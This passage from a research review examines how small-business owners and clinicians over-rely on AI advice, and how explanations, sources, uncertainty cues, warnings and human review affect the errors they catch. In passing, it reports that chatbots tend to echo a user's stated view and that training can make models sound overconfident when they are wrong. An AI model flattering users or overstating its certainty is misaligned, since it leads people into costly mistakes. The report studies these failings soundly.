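which means that the AI has to be right about 62% of the time. Above that, they gain on average from using it, and below it they lose. An owner doesn't know which side of the line a question falls on, and the same chatbot could be above it for simple tax definitions and below it for a calculation with several steps. The threshold also treats every mistake as equally costly. If a wrong answer could cost her the shop, being right 80% of the time may not be enough.

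Whether deferring to a chatbot harms a shop owner also depends on whether she has to act at all. She has to decide whether to file a tax return, so if she doesn't ask the chatbot, she has to guess. But she can usually leave her prices as they are. Her shop already works to some extent, so for a decision like that, a bad suggestion can leave her worse off than no suggestion.

The Kenyan trial shows that this risk is real, since weaker owners did worse with the adviser than with business guides that almost nobody mentioned using. The no-alternative argument would have favoured giving these owners the adviser, because they could least afford to pay anyone else for advice.

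## Do explanations, sources and warnings help owners catch errors?

An early large experiment found that explanations mostly made people more likely to accept AI advice, whether the reasons given were good or bad. Designers of AI systems have long hoped that explanations would instead help people accept advice with good reasons and reject advice with bad ones. For example, suppose a chatbot tells a baker to order 60 loaves for Saturday because a school fair will bring extra customers. The number alone might have looked plausible, but if she knows that the fair took place last week, she can reject the advice.

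### Explanations that made wrong answers convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI was more accurate than the people using it in several older studies that seemed to show explanations help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that persuades people to defer to a more accurate AI will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanation.

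Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as their participants. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, one of the researchers prepared a short argument for the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

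On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. With highlighted words added, their accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

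The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could recognise its mistakes without help. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so a few obvious AI mistakes may have taught them to ignore its advice. An owner is in a similar position when a chatbot gives a poor reason for its advice on a decision she makes every day.

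Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. An owner who learns that her tax figure may be wrong still has to find the correct one.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

People may ignore an explanation because reading it takes as much effort as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the exit it suggested, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so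 those who saw the path could check the suggestion by following it instead of solving the maze.

Highlighting the path to the AI's suggested exit did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace every step themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right also reduced over-reliance.

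The same reasoning applies to the owner who spends ten minutes checking a bread order. The check costs her $1 in time but saves only 60 cents on average when errors are rare. If an explanation cuts the check to three minutes, the cost falls to 30 cents and checking becomes worthwhile. An explanation that takes ten minutes to read would still cost her $1, more than the check saves.

The mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake. A chatbot may recommend a price of $5 because "nearby shops charge $6", and the owner can't tell from that sentence whether it is true. The explanation still helps because she now knows what to check. She can look at the prices in a competitor's shop across the street, but if the chatbot's reason is an average wage for her region, she may have no easy way to check it.

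### Explanations and source links in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the kinds of explanations that chatbots give by default. They asked 308 American adults on Prolific eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system that was right half the time, but did not learn how accurate it was. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

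| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, explanations led people to follow more of the answers, both right and wrong. Sources without explanations reduced the share of wrong answers people followed by ten percentage points and increased the share of right answers they followed by six. The evidence is clear that sources had different effects on right and wrong answers, but the six-point increase alone could be due to chance.

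Which combination is best depends on how often the chatbot is right:

right decisions = share of right advice × rate of following it + share of wrong advice × rate of rejecting it

With a chatbot that is right half the time, people would decide correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and explanations. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time and people behaved the same way, those figures would be 65.1% and 68.5%. Even explanations without sources would lead to more correct decisions than answers alone at both levels of accuracy. Explanations can therefore increase over-reliance and still improve decisions on average.

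Kim and colleagues found that most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, and that people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Those who opened one also spent about twice as long on the question. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so their carefulness may explain some of the difference.

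These sources were also better than many that owners will see. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate. Some participants said that simply having sources made an answer more credible, so a chatbot that attaches irrelevant or invented ones could make a wrong answer more persuasive. The Kenyan import business discovered the dead links in a chatbot's references only because someone tried to open them.

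Asking a chatbot to justify its answer may not help much either. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try the same questions again with follow-up requests. Participants could ask for a step-by-step explanation, ask why the answer might be wrong, or tell ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

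One participant in this study did find a mistake by checking a source after initially accepting ChatGPT's answer. The question involved doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, and ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. An owner could similarly use a link to check one assumption, such as the income limit for a tax scheme, without redoing the whole calculation.

### Contradictions that a reader can see

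Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the main experiment contradicted themselves. One paired the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at just under half. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

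The contradictions occurred naturally in only three questions, and people may have found those questions easier for other reasons. Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, about seven in ten people still accepted an answer that contradicted its own explanation. A shopkeeper might similarly read that a price of 90 shillings keeps her 20% margin on an item that costs her 80, and not notice that the margin is only 11%.

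Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, much as the blue line made mistakes obvious in the maze. This would help users catch errors that are visible in the text, but not a consistent argument based on a false number. A chatbot that contradicted itself less often would also give users fewer of these clues.

### When the chatbot sounds unsure

People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that training can make this worse, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong. The researchers suggest that models express doubt in words such as "I'm not sure" or give a confidence score.

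Expressions of uncertainty help owners catch errors only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* reviews research which found that, in English, models were less accurate when they used words that express certainty. An owner who checks only the hesitant answers could therefore miss many mistakes.

The wording of a warning may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but" was less effective.

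Villavicencio and colleagues varied how precisely the system showed where it was uncertain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could search the web or open links to check them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

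The researchers calculated the shading from the probability that the model had assigned to each word it produced:

uncertainty = 1 − probability

When the model had built a word from several pieces, the researchers first combined the probabilities of the pieces. For a word made of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the combined probability is the square root of their product, or 0.6, and the uncertainty is 40%. But this measures uncertainty about which word to use, which can differ from uncertainty about the fact. A model may split its probability between "shop" and "store" when either would be true, or assign a high probability to an outdated tax rate.

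| How the system showed uncertainty | Effect compared with showing none |
|---|---|
| Score for the whole answer | People were less confident in their own answers, but agreed with the AI no less |
| Score for each step | People were less confident and checked outside sources less |
| Shading on individual words | People agreed with the AI more |

None of the uncertainty displays reliably improved accuracy. The medical questions were hard, so people may have been unlikely to find the right answer even when they became suspicious. The displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of detail. But people checked outside sources less, which is a reason for caution because they seem to have relied on the model's scores instead of independent evidence. The researchers deliberately kept scores that were too confident on some wrong answers,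 as real scores often are.

The results for the whole-answer score also show why a drop in the user's confidence is a poor measure of success. An owner might feel less sure about a tax calculation because the chatbot reports 60% confidence, but file it anyway because she has no better alternative.

### Warnings on every answer and warnings on risky ones

Most chatbots carry a general disclaimer that they can make mistakes. It appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help an owner tell them apart. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong. An owner who takes the disclaimer seriously has to check all 100 or choose some at random. If she has time for 28, she can expect to check only five or six of the 20 wrong answers.

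Now suppose a warning appears on 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. If she checks those 28 answers, she will see 12 of the 20 mistakes, about twice as many as if she checked 28 answers at random. However, eight of the 72 answers without a warning are also wrong, and she may check these less than before because she treats the lack of a warning as approval.

There is little evidence here that general disclaimers change what people do. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which a disclaimer about the limits of LLMs reduced excessive trust, but a person can trust a chatbot less and still follow it. Skitka warned the students in her flight simulation, but they still followed most of the wrong instructions. The researchers in Kenya also warned the owners, and weaker owners still did worse. The warnings clearly were not enough. They may have helped somewhat, but neither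 study tested this by including a group that had the AI without the warning.

The evidence for specific warnings is better, but it comes from research on a prediction algorithm rather than a chatbot. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an algorithm's predictions when some cases resemble the data it learned from and others do not. For example, a bakery's forecasting software that learned from ordinary Saturdays might have to predict sales on the day of a festival. The baker should adjust that forecast much more than one for an ordinary Saturday.

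People in the experiments did not vary their adjustments enough. If the right correction is two extra loaves on an ordinary Saturday and 30 on the festival, a baker who adds ten both times will order eight too many on the Saturday and 20 too few for the festival. Participants who faced both familiar and unusual cases ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who faced only one kind.

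The researchers then added alerts, with warnings for cases outside the algorithm's experience and endorsements for cases within it. Warnings reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements by 28%, and the two together by 49%. *Warnings and Endorsements* also reports that the alerts worked for cases only slightly outside the algorithm's experience.

The 49% figure describes how far people's predictions were from the best one, not how many mistakes they made. If participants in the experiment with alerts started as far off as those in the earlier experiment, then even with both alerts they would be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case.

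Alerts about unusual cases are easier to build for a sales forecast than for a chatbot. Forecasting software can compare a festival Saturday with the dates and sales figures in its records. An owner's question about a market licence may resemble many in the text a chatbot was trained on, even though none of them gives the rule for her town. A business tool could still warn her about gaps, for example when it recommends a price without her costs or answers a tax question without an official source. The experiments do not show whether owners would respond to these warnings as people did to the alerts.

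### Checking a plan against the owner's own words

None of the experiments in this section tested people with limited literacy. Bansal and colleagues accepted only experienced online workers who passed a screening test, and Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited native English speakers. The people who struggled with the written directions in the mazes were not poor readers, but their difficulty suggests that an explanation loses its value if it is hard to follow, and slow readers will find more explanations hard to follow.

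*Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) reports that busy owners could not leave their businesses for AI literacy training. The researchers therefore built BizChat, a tool that drafts business plans, around the owners' own businesses, which they already understood. *Evaluating Beyond the Screen* (Zhao, Pineda and colleagues, 2026) describes an addition to BizChat that helps owners check the plans it writes. An owner could miss out on a loan because of a wrong price or an invented product in a plan.

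The tool links each claim in the plan to what the owner originally told it. Suppose a tailor says that she sews school uniforms for $18 each. She would check her plan as follows:

1. She opens a section of the plan and sees three panels side by side. One shows what she said and how the system summarised it, another shows the text it wrote, and the third has space for her feedback.
2. She clicks the card containing her statement about uniforms, and the tool highlights the matching text in the plan.
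3. She sees that the plan gives the price as $28. She can also look at the summary to find out whether the system misunderstood her or changed the number later.
4. She gives feedback, and the tool suggests a correction. She can edit the correction or approve it before it goes into the plan.

This makes checking easier, as the highlighted path did in the maze. The evidence is already beside the claim, in her own words, so she does not have to find and judge an outside source. She is also a better source on her prices than any website, so she can recognise the mistake herself. She still has to read the plan, which could be hard for an owner who dictated her answers because she struggles with text.

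An invented product is harder to find than a wrong price. If the plan falsely claims that the tailor offers embroidery, none of her statements should match that claim, so she has to notice text that no card highlights. The tool could also link the claim to a loosely related statement about sewing, which would make it look supported.

Zhao and colleagues tried the tool with 14 people at workshops, where participants also discussed their plans with each other. They did not count how many errors people caught or compare drafts that had links with drafts that did not. The design is well reasoned, but it is still unknown whether it reduces over-reliance.

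Even if the links work perfectly, they show only whether the plan matches what the owner said. If the tailor says each uniform costs her $10 to make but forgets thread and electricity, the plan will contain the same mistake, and the link will show that the figure matches what she said. If the plan omits a licence she never mentioned, there is no text for the tool to highlight. And if she plans to open a second shop in a town with no school, the plan may match everything she said about her prices, products and opening hours, but the new shop may still have no customers.

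## Do pauses, second opinions and human review reduce harm?

Clinicians in Nairobi made 13% fewer treatment errors when an AI system reviewed their decisions during the visit. This is good evidence that a check can work in a low-resource setting, although patients did not recover measurably more often. Small-business owners can also decide before they see the AI's advice, ask a second source, or show a plan to other people. The evidence for these checks comes mostly from online experiments and workshops where nobody counted errors.

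### Deciding before seeing the advice

One form of cognitive forcing asks people for their own answer before they see the advice. A baker who writes down a plan for 40 loaves before she opens the chatbot will notice if it recommends 60, and may ask why. If she has no number of her own, 60 could look reasonable. Other forms of cognitive forcing make people wait for the advice or request it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs for reducing over-reliance in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants had to swap an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A company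 that adds one of these designs to its chatbot may therefore annoy its customers, and those who dislike effortful thinking may benefit least.

That experiment predates ChatGPT, but doctors in the 2026 study of skin conditions also deferred more to the AI if they saw its answer before forming their own. Deciding first does not eliminate over-reliance, however. Everyone in the aircraft experiment decided first, and some still followed wrong advice.

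An owner's first answer prompts her to check the advice only when the two differ. The owner who asked a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions would have got 73 right alone, while the chatbot got 80 right. They would have disagreed on 33 questions, with only her answer right on 13 and only the chatbot's right on 20. By checking those 33, she could have found 13 of the chatbot's 20 mistakes. She would have made the other seven mistakes herself, so nothing would have prompted her to check them. An owner can find fewer mistakes this way on subjects she knows less about.

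She should also keep her first answer out of the chat. Chatbots tend to support the view a user expresses, so if she types that she was going to order 40 loaves, she may get reasons to order 40 instead of a disagreement that could have alerted her to a mistake.

Making advice harder to reach can lead people to go without it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* describes a city-manager game in which participants sometimes had to type a code within a time limit to see a recommendation. They saw the recommendation in 50.7% of rounds with four-character codes but only 24.6% with ten-character codes. Some participants tried and failed, but in more than half of the rounds with the longest codes, participants did not try. This was not a test of cognitive forcing, because the codes required typing rather than thought and everyone received them in the same order. Still, an owner who faces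 an obstacle before every answer may stop asking, even when the advice would have helped.

BizChat, the Pittsburgh tool for writing business plans, makes owners pause by asking about their products, customers and strategy before it writes a draft. *Towards Designing for Resilience* quotes a business consultant who thought that owners who "survive the gauntlet" of questions could learn a lot about themselves. But BizChat also suggests answers to its questions. In conversations of six or seven turns, users clicked for ideas about three times on average, so the AI supplied some of the ideas that owners were supposed to come up with themselves.

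When an owner's website contained enough information, BizChat skipped the questions and wrote the plan. This disappointed a designer with 15 years in business, who had come to think through what could go wrong. The researchers recommend "productive friction", deliberate pauses that people can skip when they need a quick draft. They acknowledge that some users might always skip the pauses, and they have not tested whether the pauses reduce errors.

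### Asking a second source

An owner who doubts one chatbot can ask another or pay an accountant. Researchers also used the city-manager game, which 69 people played as part of a university course, to study how people combine such sources. They presented the "enterprise AI" as the city's own system and the "personal AI" as an outside assistant, then estimated how much weight participants gave each input in their final forecasts.

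| Advice shown | Weight on own first forecast | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Both AI systems | 0.35 | 0.37 enterprise, 0.28 personal |

People did not clearly prefer one source. The estimates for single sources are imprecise, and averaging the weight each participant gave the advice reversed the sources' order (0.44 for the human expert, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the enterprise AI). Nobody saw the human expert's advice beside an AI system's, so the experiment can't show whether an owner would believe her accountant or her chatbot when they disagree.

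Suppose a baker's first guess of 40 loaves is right, but a chatbot recommends 60. If she gives its advice the same weight as participants gave the enterprise AI's, she orders 53. If a second chatbot also recommends 60, she still orders 53, and if it recommends 40, she orders about 47. The second opinion helps only if the second chatbot does not make the same mistake as the first.

People may not get the full benefit of a second opinion even when the recommendations' mistakes differ. In some rounds, the researchers set the two recommendations equally far above and below the right answer, so a simple average would have been exactly right. Participants' final forecasts still missed by an average of 24.9 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, compared with 30.3 when the researchers left the advice unadjusted. That difference could be due to chance. The errors did not cancel because participants gave some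 weight to their own first forecasts and did not always treat the two recommendations equally.

Averaging also makes sense only for quantities. When one chatbot gives 15 April as a filing deadline and another gives 15 June, an owner who averages the two and files in mid-May will be late if the first is right. The disagreement is a useful sign that she should look up the date. For questions of law or tax, an official website or an accountant is usually a better second source than another chatbot, because either is less likely to repeat the first chatbot's mistake.

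### Showing the plan to other people

Another trader may have information that neither the owner nor the chatbot has. In 2025, researchers introduced BizChat at four workshops in a Pittsburgh community makerspace that supports entrepreneurs. They analysed data from 30 users, 21 from the workshops and nine who had heard about the tool from others. They also interviewed ten people, two of whom worked supporting entrepreneurs.

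Workshop participants noticed that the AI produced incorrect product descriptions and market analyses too generic to fit their real customers. Owners could recognise these errors from knowledge of their own firms. Finding them led to group discussions about how accurate the AI was and how to judge its output, which let others know what to look for.

Peers also helped participants with their plans. A jewelry and clothing designer got help from a friend with the financial projections for her plan, then used the plan to win a place at a major fashion event. Her acceptance doesn't show that the projections were accurate. Another participant kept meeting a fellow attendee to refine their plans.

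Most users changed little in the tool. Among the 20 with suitable records, the average user made 0.77 edits by hand and accepted 0.77 of the AI's suggested changes. They may have revised their plans elsewhere, or the drafts may have needed few changes. But the consultant worried that the AI might invent details missing from an owner's website, saying, "It sounds compelling, so people are not going to challenge it."

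In Maryland, Zhao and colleagues made the review a group activity. Over three sessions, 14 attendees discussed their plans in pairs and as a group. They asked for printed copies and compared plans using paper rubrics, which list criteria for judging them. BizChat's links showed each claim beside the owner's own words, so a neighbour could check it too.

However, Zhao and colleagues don't give an example of a neighbour catching an error. One of the two attendees they interviewed afterward had shown her plan to two people. One called it "official", and the other wanted to "bulk it up". Both comments were about how the plan looked or how much it contained, not whether it was true. A reader who doesn't know the business may judge a plan by its polish, and AI can easily produce a polished plan.

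Neither study measured how many errors people avoided, and neither included owners who reviewed their plans alone. Other experiments give mixed results. Skitka's pairs of students made no fewer errors than students working alone, but managers who discussed Nvidia's share price with colleagues became more cautious. Skitka's partners saw the same instruments, so they may have had little to add, whereas a fellow trader who paid for the same licence last year has new information to offer.

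A review group might also make an owner more careful before anyone reads her plan. The Kenyan and Nigerian workers did their most careful "release work" when someone outside the firm might challenge the result, and an owner with a group meeting coming up would expect a similar challenge. But meetings take her away from her shop, and she has to show her figures to people who may compete with her. One Pittsburgh participant feared that lenders would turn him down and then profit from his ideas.

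### AI that reviews a decision already made

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, treat patients. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes each time she finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or medicines. A green tick means the tool found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice she can open or ignore, and a red alert opens a window she must acknowledge before continuing. She makes the final decision in every case.

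The clinician writes down her diagnosis before the tool comments on it, so she decides first and then gets a second opinion. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

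*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. The table shows the results after a one-month introductory period.

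| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnosis error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 50%. By the doctors' standard, about half of visits still included a treatment error even when an AI system had reviewed the decision.

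The review also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 for those without. At an extra 3.4 minutes per visit, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, although the review also prevented other kinds of error. The AI itself cost only 4 cents per patient in a later trial.

The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a clinician who took green as approval would have missed many errors. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of tests.

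OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, helped analyse the results and selected the doctors who rated the visits. These doctors agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. They judged the care from written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

An owner could try something similar by describing a decision to a chatbot and asking what she has missed. But Penda gave its tool Kenyan medical guidelines, details of its clinics and examples of each kind of alert. A general chatbot that has no information about the owner's costs or local rules has much less to check her decision against.

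### What made clinicians act on the alerts

Penda's first version of the tool, in 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The 2025 version ran automatically, but in its first weeks clinicians still left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran but clinicians saw no alerts.

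Some of the problems were technical:

- The tool had become slow under heavy use, so advice could arrive too late. Penda reduced the average wait to less than three seconds.
- An early design reviewed decisions only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda moved the review to the moment she finished each section.
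- In testing, too many red alerts appeared for missing details of a patient's history. Penda made the threshold more lenient so that clinicians would not start ignoring the alerts.
- Clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick.

Managers then worked on how clinicians used the tool. They asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit rather than afterwards. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and gave weekly coaching. Penda also told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers, which surprised many of them.

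The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and by 12.7% in the following weeks. Penda made many changes at once and clinicians were gaining experience, so we can't tell from the study which change mattered most.

Clinicians with the tool also made fewer decisions over time that set off an alert. The share of visits with a red first verdict in any category fell from 45% to 35% in their group, but did not fall in the group without the tool.

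Ignoring or missing an alert could have serious consequences. One infant died after the tool had repeatedly recommended checking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. This happened in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably, so the clinician may not have seen the recommendations. Korom and colleagues found no safety report in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative.

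Most shop owners have no manager who notices when they dismiss a warning. A lender, cooperative or support organisation that provides an AI adviser could do some of this monitoring. But it would need to see the owners' decisions as well as their questions, and some owners would reasonably refuse to share that information.

### Better decisions without measurably better outcomes

Korom and colleagues found no clear improvement in patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

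A later trial at 16 Penda clinics was designed to measure outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Six Kenyan family doctors judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports no significant change in short-term patient outcomes.

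Accounts of the trial differ on whether treatment failed more or less often with the tool. The medical reference service epocrates reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, while WEMU reports a 23% decrease in failures. Statistical adjustment for differences between the groups might explain the contradiction. Both report that the difference was not significant, so neither figure is good evidence of benefit or harm.

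Treatment failure was so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers. That is about 14 times as many as this one had. The trial does support the tool's safety. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, according to epocrates. But up to one in ten may not have been, so clinicians still needed to be able to reject alerts.

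### Safeguards that nobody has tested on small firms

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the Kenyan trial's researchers suggest that AI business advisers pass high-stakes decisions to a human, collect details about the business before giving advice, and provide checklists. They also suggest warning owners about tactics that destroy profit margins and looking for groups of users who do worse with the AI adviser. They don't report testing any of these proposals.

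Human help can be inexpensive if few questions require it. In the Kenyan trial, about 275 owners sent an average of 17 messages each, or nearly 4,700 in total. If one message in ten had gone to a person who spent ten minutes on it, the work would have taken about 78 hours. At $10 an hour, that is less than $3 per owner, while in-person training usually costs hundreds of dollars. But it is hard to choose which messages need a person, because an owner's question about a discount may not look high-stakes even if it is.

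A warning about margins seems like a good fit for the discounts that may have hurt weaker owners. The adviser could ask what an item costs and calculate how many more the owner would have to sell after a price cut to make the same profit. But Penda's first month suggests that a correct warning may achieve little if people can dismiss it without consequence.

### When is a check worth its cost?

An owner can't check everything, so she needs a way to choose. The rule for checking a bread order works for other decisions too. In symbols, a check is worth making when

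p × d × L > c

with p for the chance of an error, d for the chance of catching it, L for the loss and c for the cost of the check.

Suppose an owner asks a chatbot how to dismiss an employee. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and following a wrong answer would cost her $2,000. A $40 call to an employment adviser would catch 80% of mistakes. The call would save her 10% × 80% × $2,000 = $160 on average, which is more than the $40 fee, so she should make it.

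Now suppose she asks for a caption for a photograph of her bread, and a bad one would cost her $20 in lost sales. With the same chances, a check saves her 10% × 80% × $20 = $1.60 on average. If the check takes $5 worth of her time, she should post the caption without checking it.

She rarely knows p, but she can work out how high it has to be:

p > c / (d × L)

For the dismissal, the threshold is $40 / (80% × $2,000), or 2.5%. The call is worthwhile whether the chatbot is wrong 5% or 30% of the time, so she doesn't need to know which. For the caption, the threshold is about 31%.

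She can also use the formula to choose between checks. Suppose that asking a second chatbot costs $1 of her time but catches only 30% of mistakes about dismissal, because the two chatbots share many of them. That check saves $60 on average, for a net gain of $59. The call is the better choice, even though it costs more, because its net gain is $120. If she skips the call because the two chatbots agree, she gives up most of the protection she could have had.

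One check may help with more than one decision. If the adviser explains the notice rules and the owner writes them down, she can use them for the next dismissal too, until the law changes. She could also save up several questions for one call.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a check never leads her to reject good advice. To allow for this, she has to subtract what such rejections cost:

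gain from checking = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G − c

Here f is the chance that the check wrongly rejects good advice, and G is what that advice would have earned the owner. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a café start selling breakfast. There is an 80% chance that the idea is good and will earn the owner $200, and a 20% chance that it is bad and will lose her $200. A cautious friend would talk her out of 60% of bad ideas but also 25% of good ones. On average, the friend saves her $24 by stopping bad ideas and costs her $40 by stopping good ones, so she would do better without the friend's opinion, even though it is free.

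The rule also gives every dollar of loss the same weight. An owner with $10,000 in savings can survive a $2,000 mistake, but one with $1,500 may have to close her shop. If the shop earns $200 a month and she needs a year to reopen, she loses another $2,400, which raises L to $4,400. The call to the employment adviser is then worth $352 on average instead of $160.

But the owner who most needs the call may also find it hardest to pay $40. She could ask a free public labour office instead. If the visit costs her $10 in lost trade and the office catches 60% of mistakes, she saves $120 on average, not counting the risk of closing. If no such office exists, she can often postpone the dismissal until she finds someone to ask. She can't postpone a tax deadline, so she has to ask about that early enough to check the answer.

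## Does training reduce over-reliance?

Short lessons about AI do not reliably stop people from following wrong advice, and one such lesson made people reject more correct advice. Practising on real AI answers with immediate feedback on which ones were wrong looks more promising. But the experiments that measured reliance mostly tested students and volunteers, while the trials that trained business owners measured sales, profits and business practices.

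### What training could change

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how to win back customers, and it suggests a 10% price cut. If she has learned how to use the tool, she may include her costs in the question and get a suggestion that suits her shop better. If she has learned how AI fails, she may remember that chatbots recommend discounts without data on a shop's margins, and check this suggestion. If she has learned how to run a business, she can work out how many more items she would have to sell to make up for the cut, whoever suggested it.

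Learning to operate a chatbot could also make over-reliance worse. An owner who asks a detailed question gets an answer that includes her street, products and prices, so it may seem right for her shop even when it is wrong. The Kenyan owners' short introduction to the AI adviser covered how to operate it, and weaker owners still ended up worse off. But no group used the adviser without this training, so its effect can't be separated from the adviser's.

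### A four-minute lesson

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a lesson on how AI fails. They invited 72 Estonian high schools, of which ten took part, and analysed results from 36 students aged 18 or 19. Nineteen students, chosen at random, spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief general introduction.

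The students then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT. Half of the answers were wrong. For each puzzle, they could use ChatGPT's answer or choose another. The intervals in the table follow from the averages and spreads that Puppart and Aru report.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers used | 48.7% | 55.9% | −7 points (−27 to 13) |
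| Right answers rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% | +18 points (2 to 33) |

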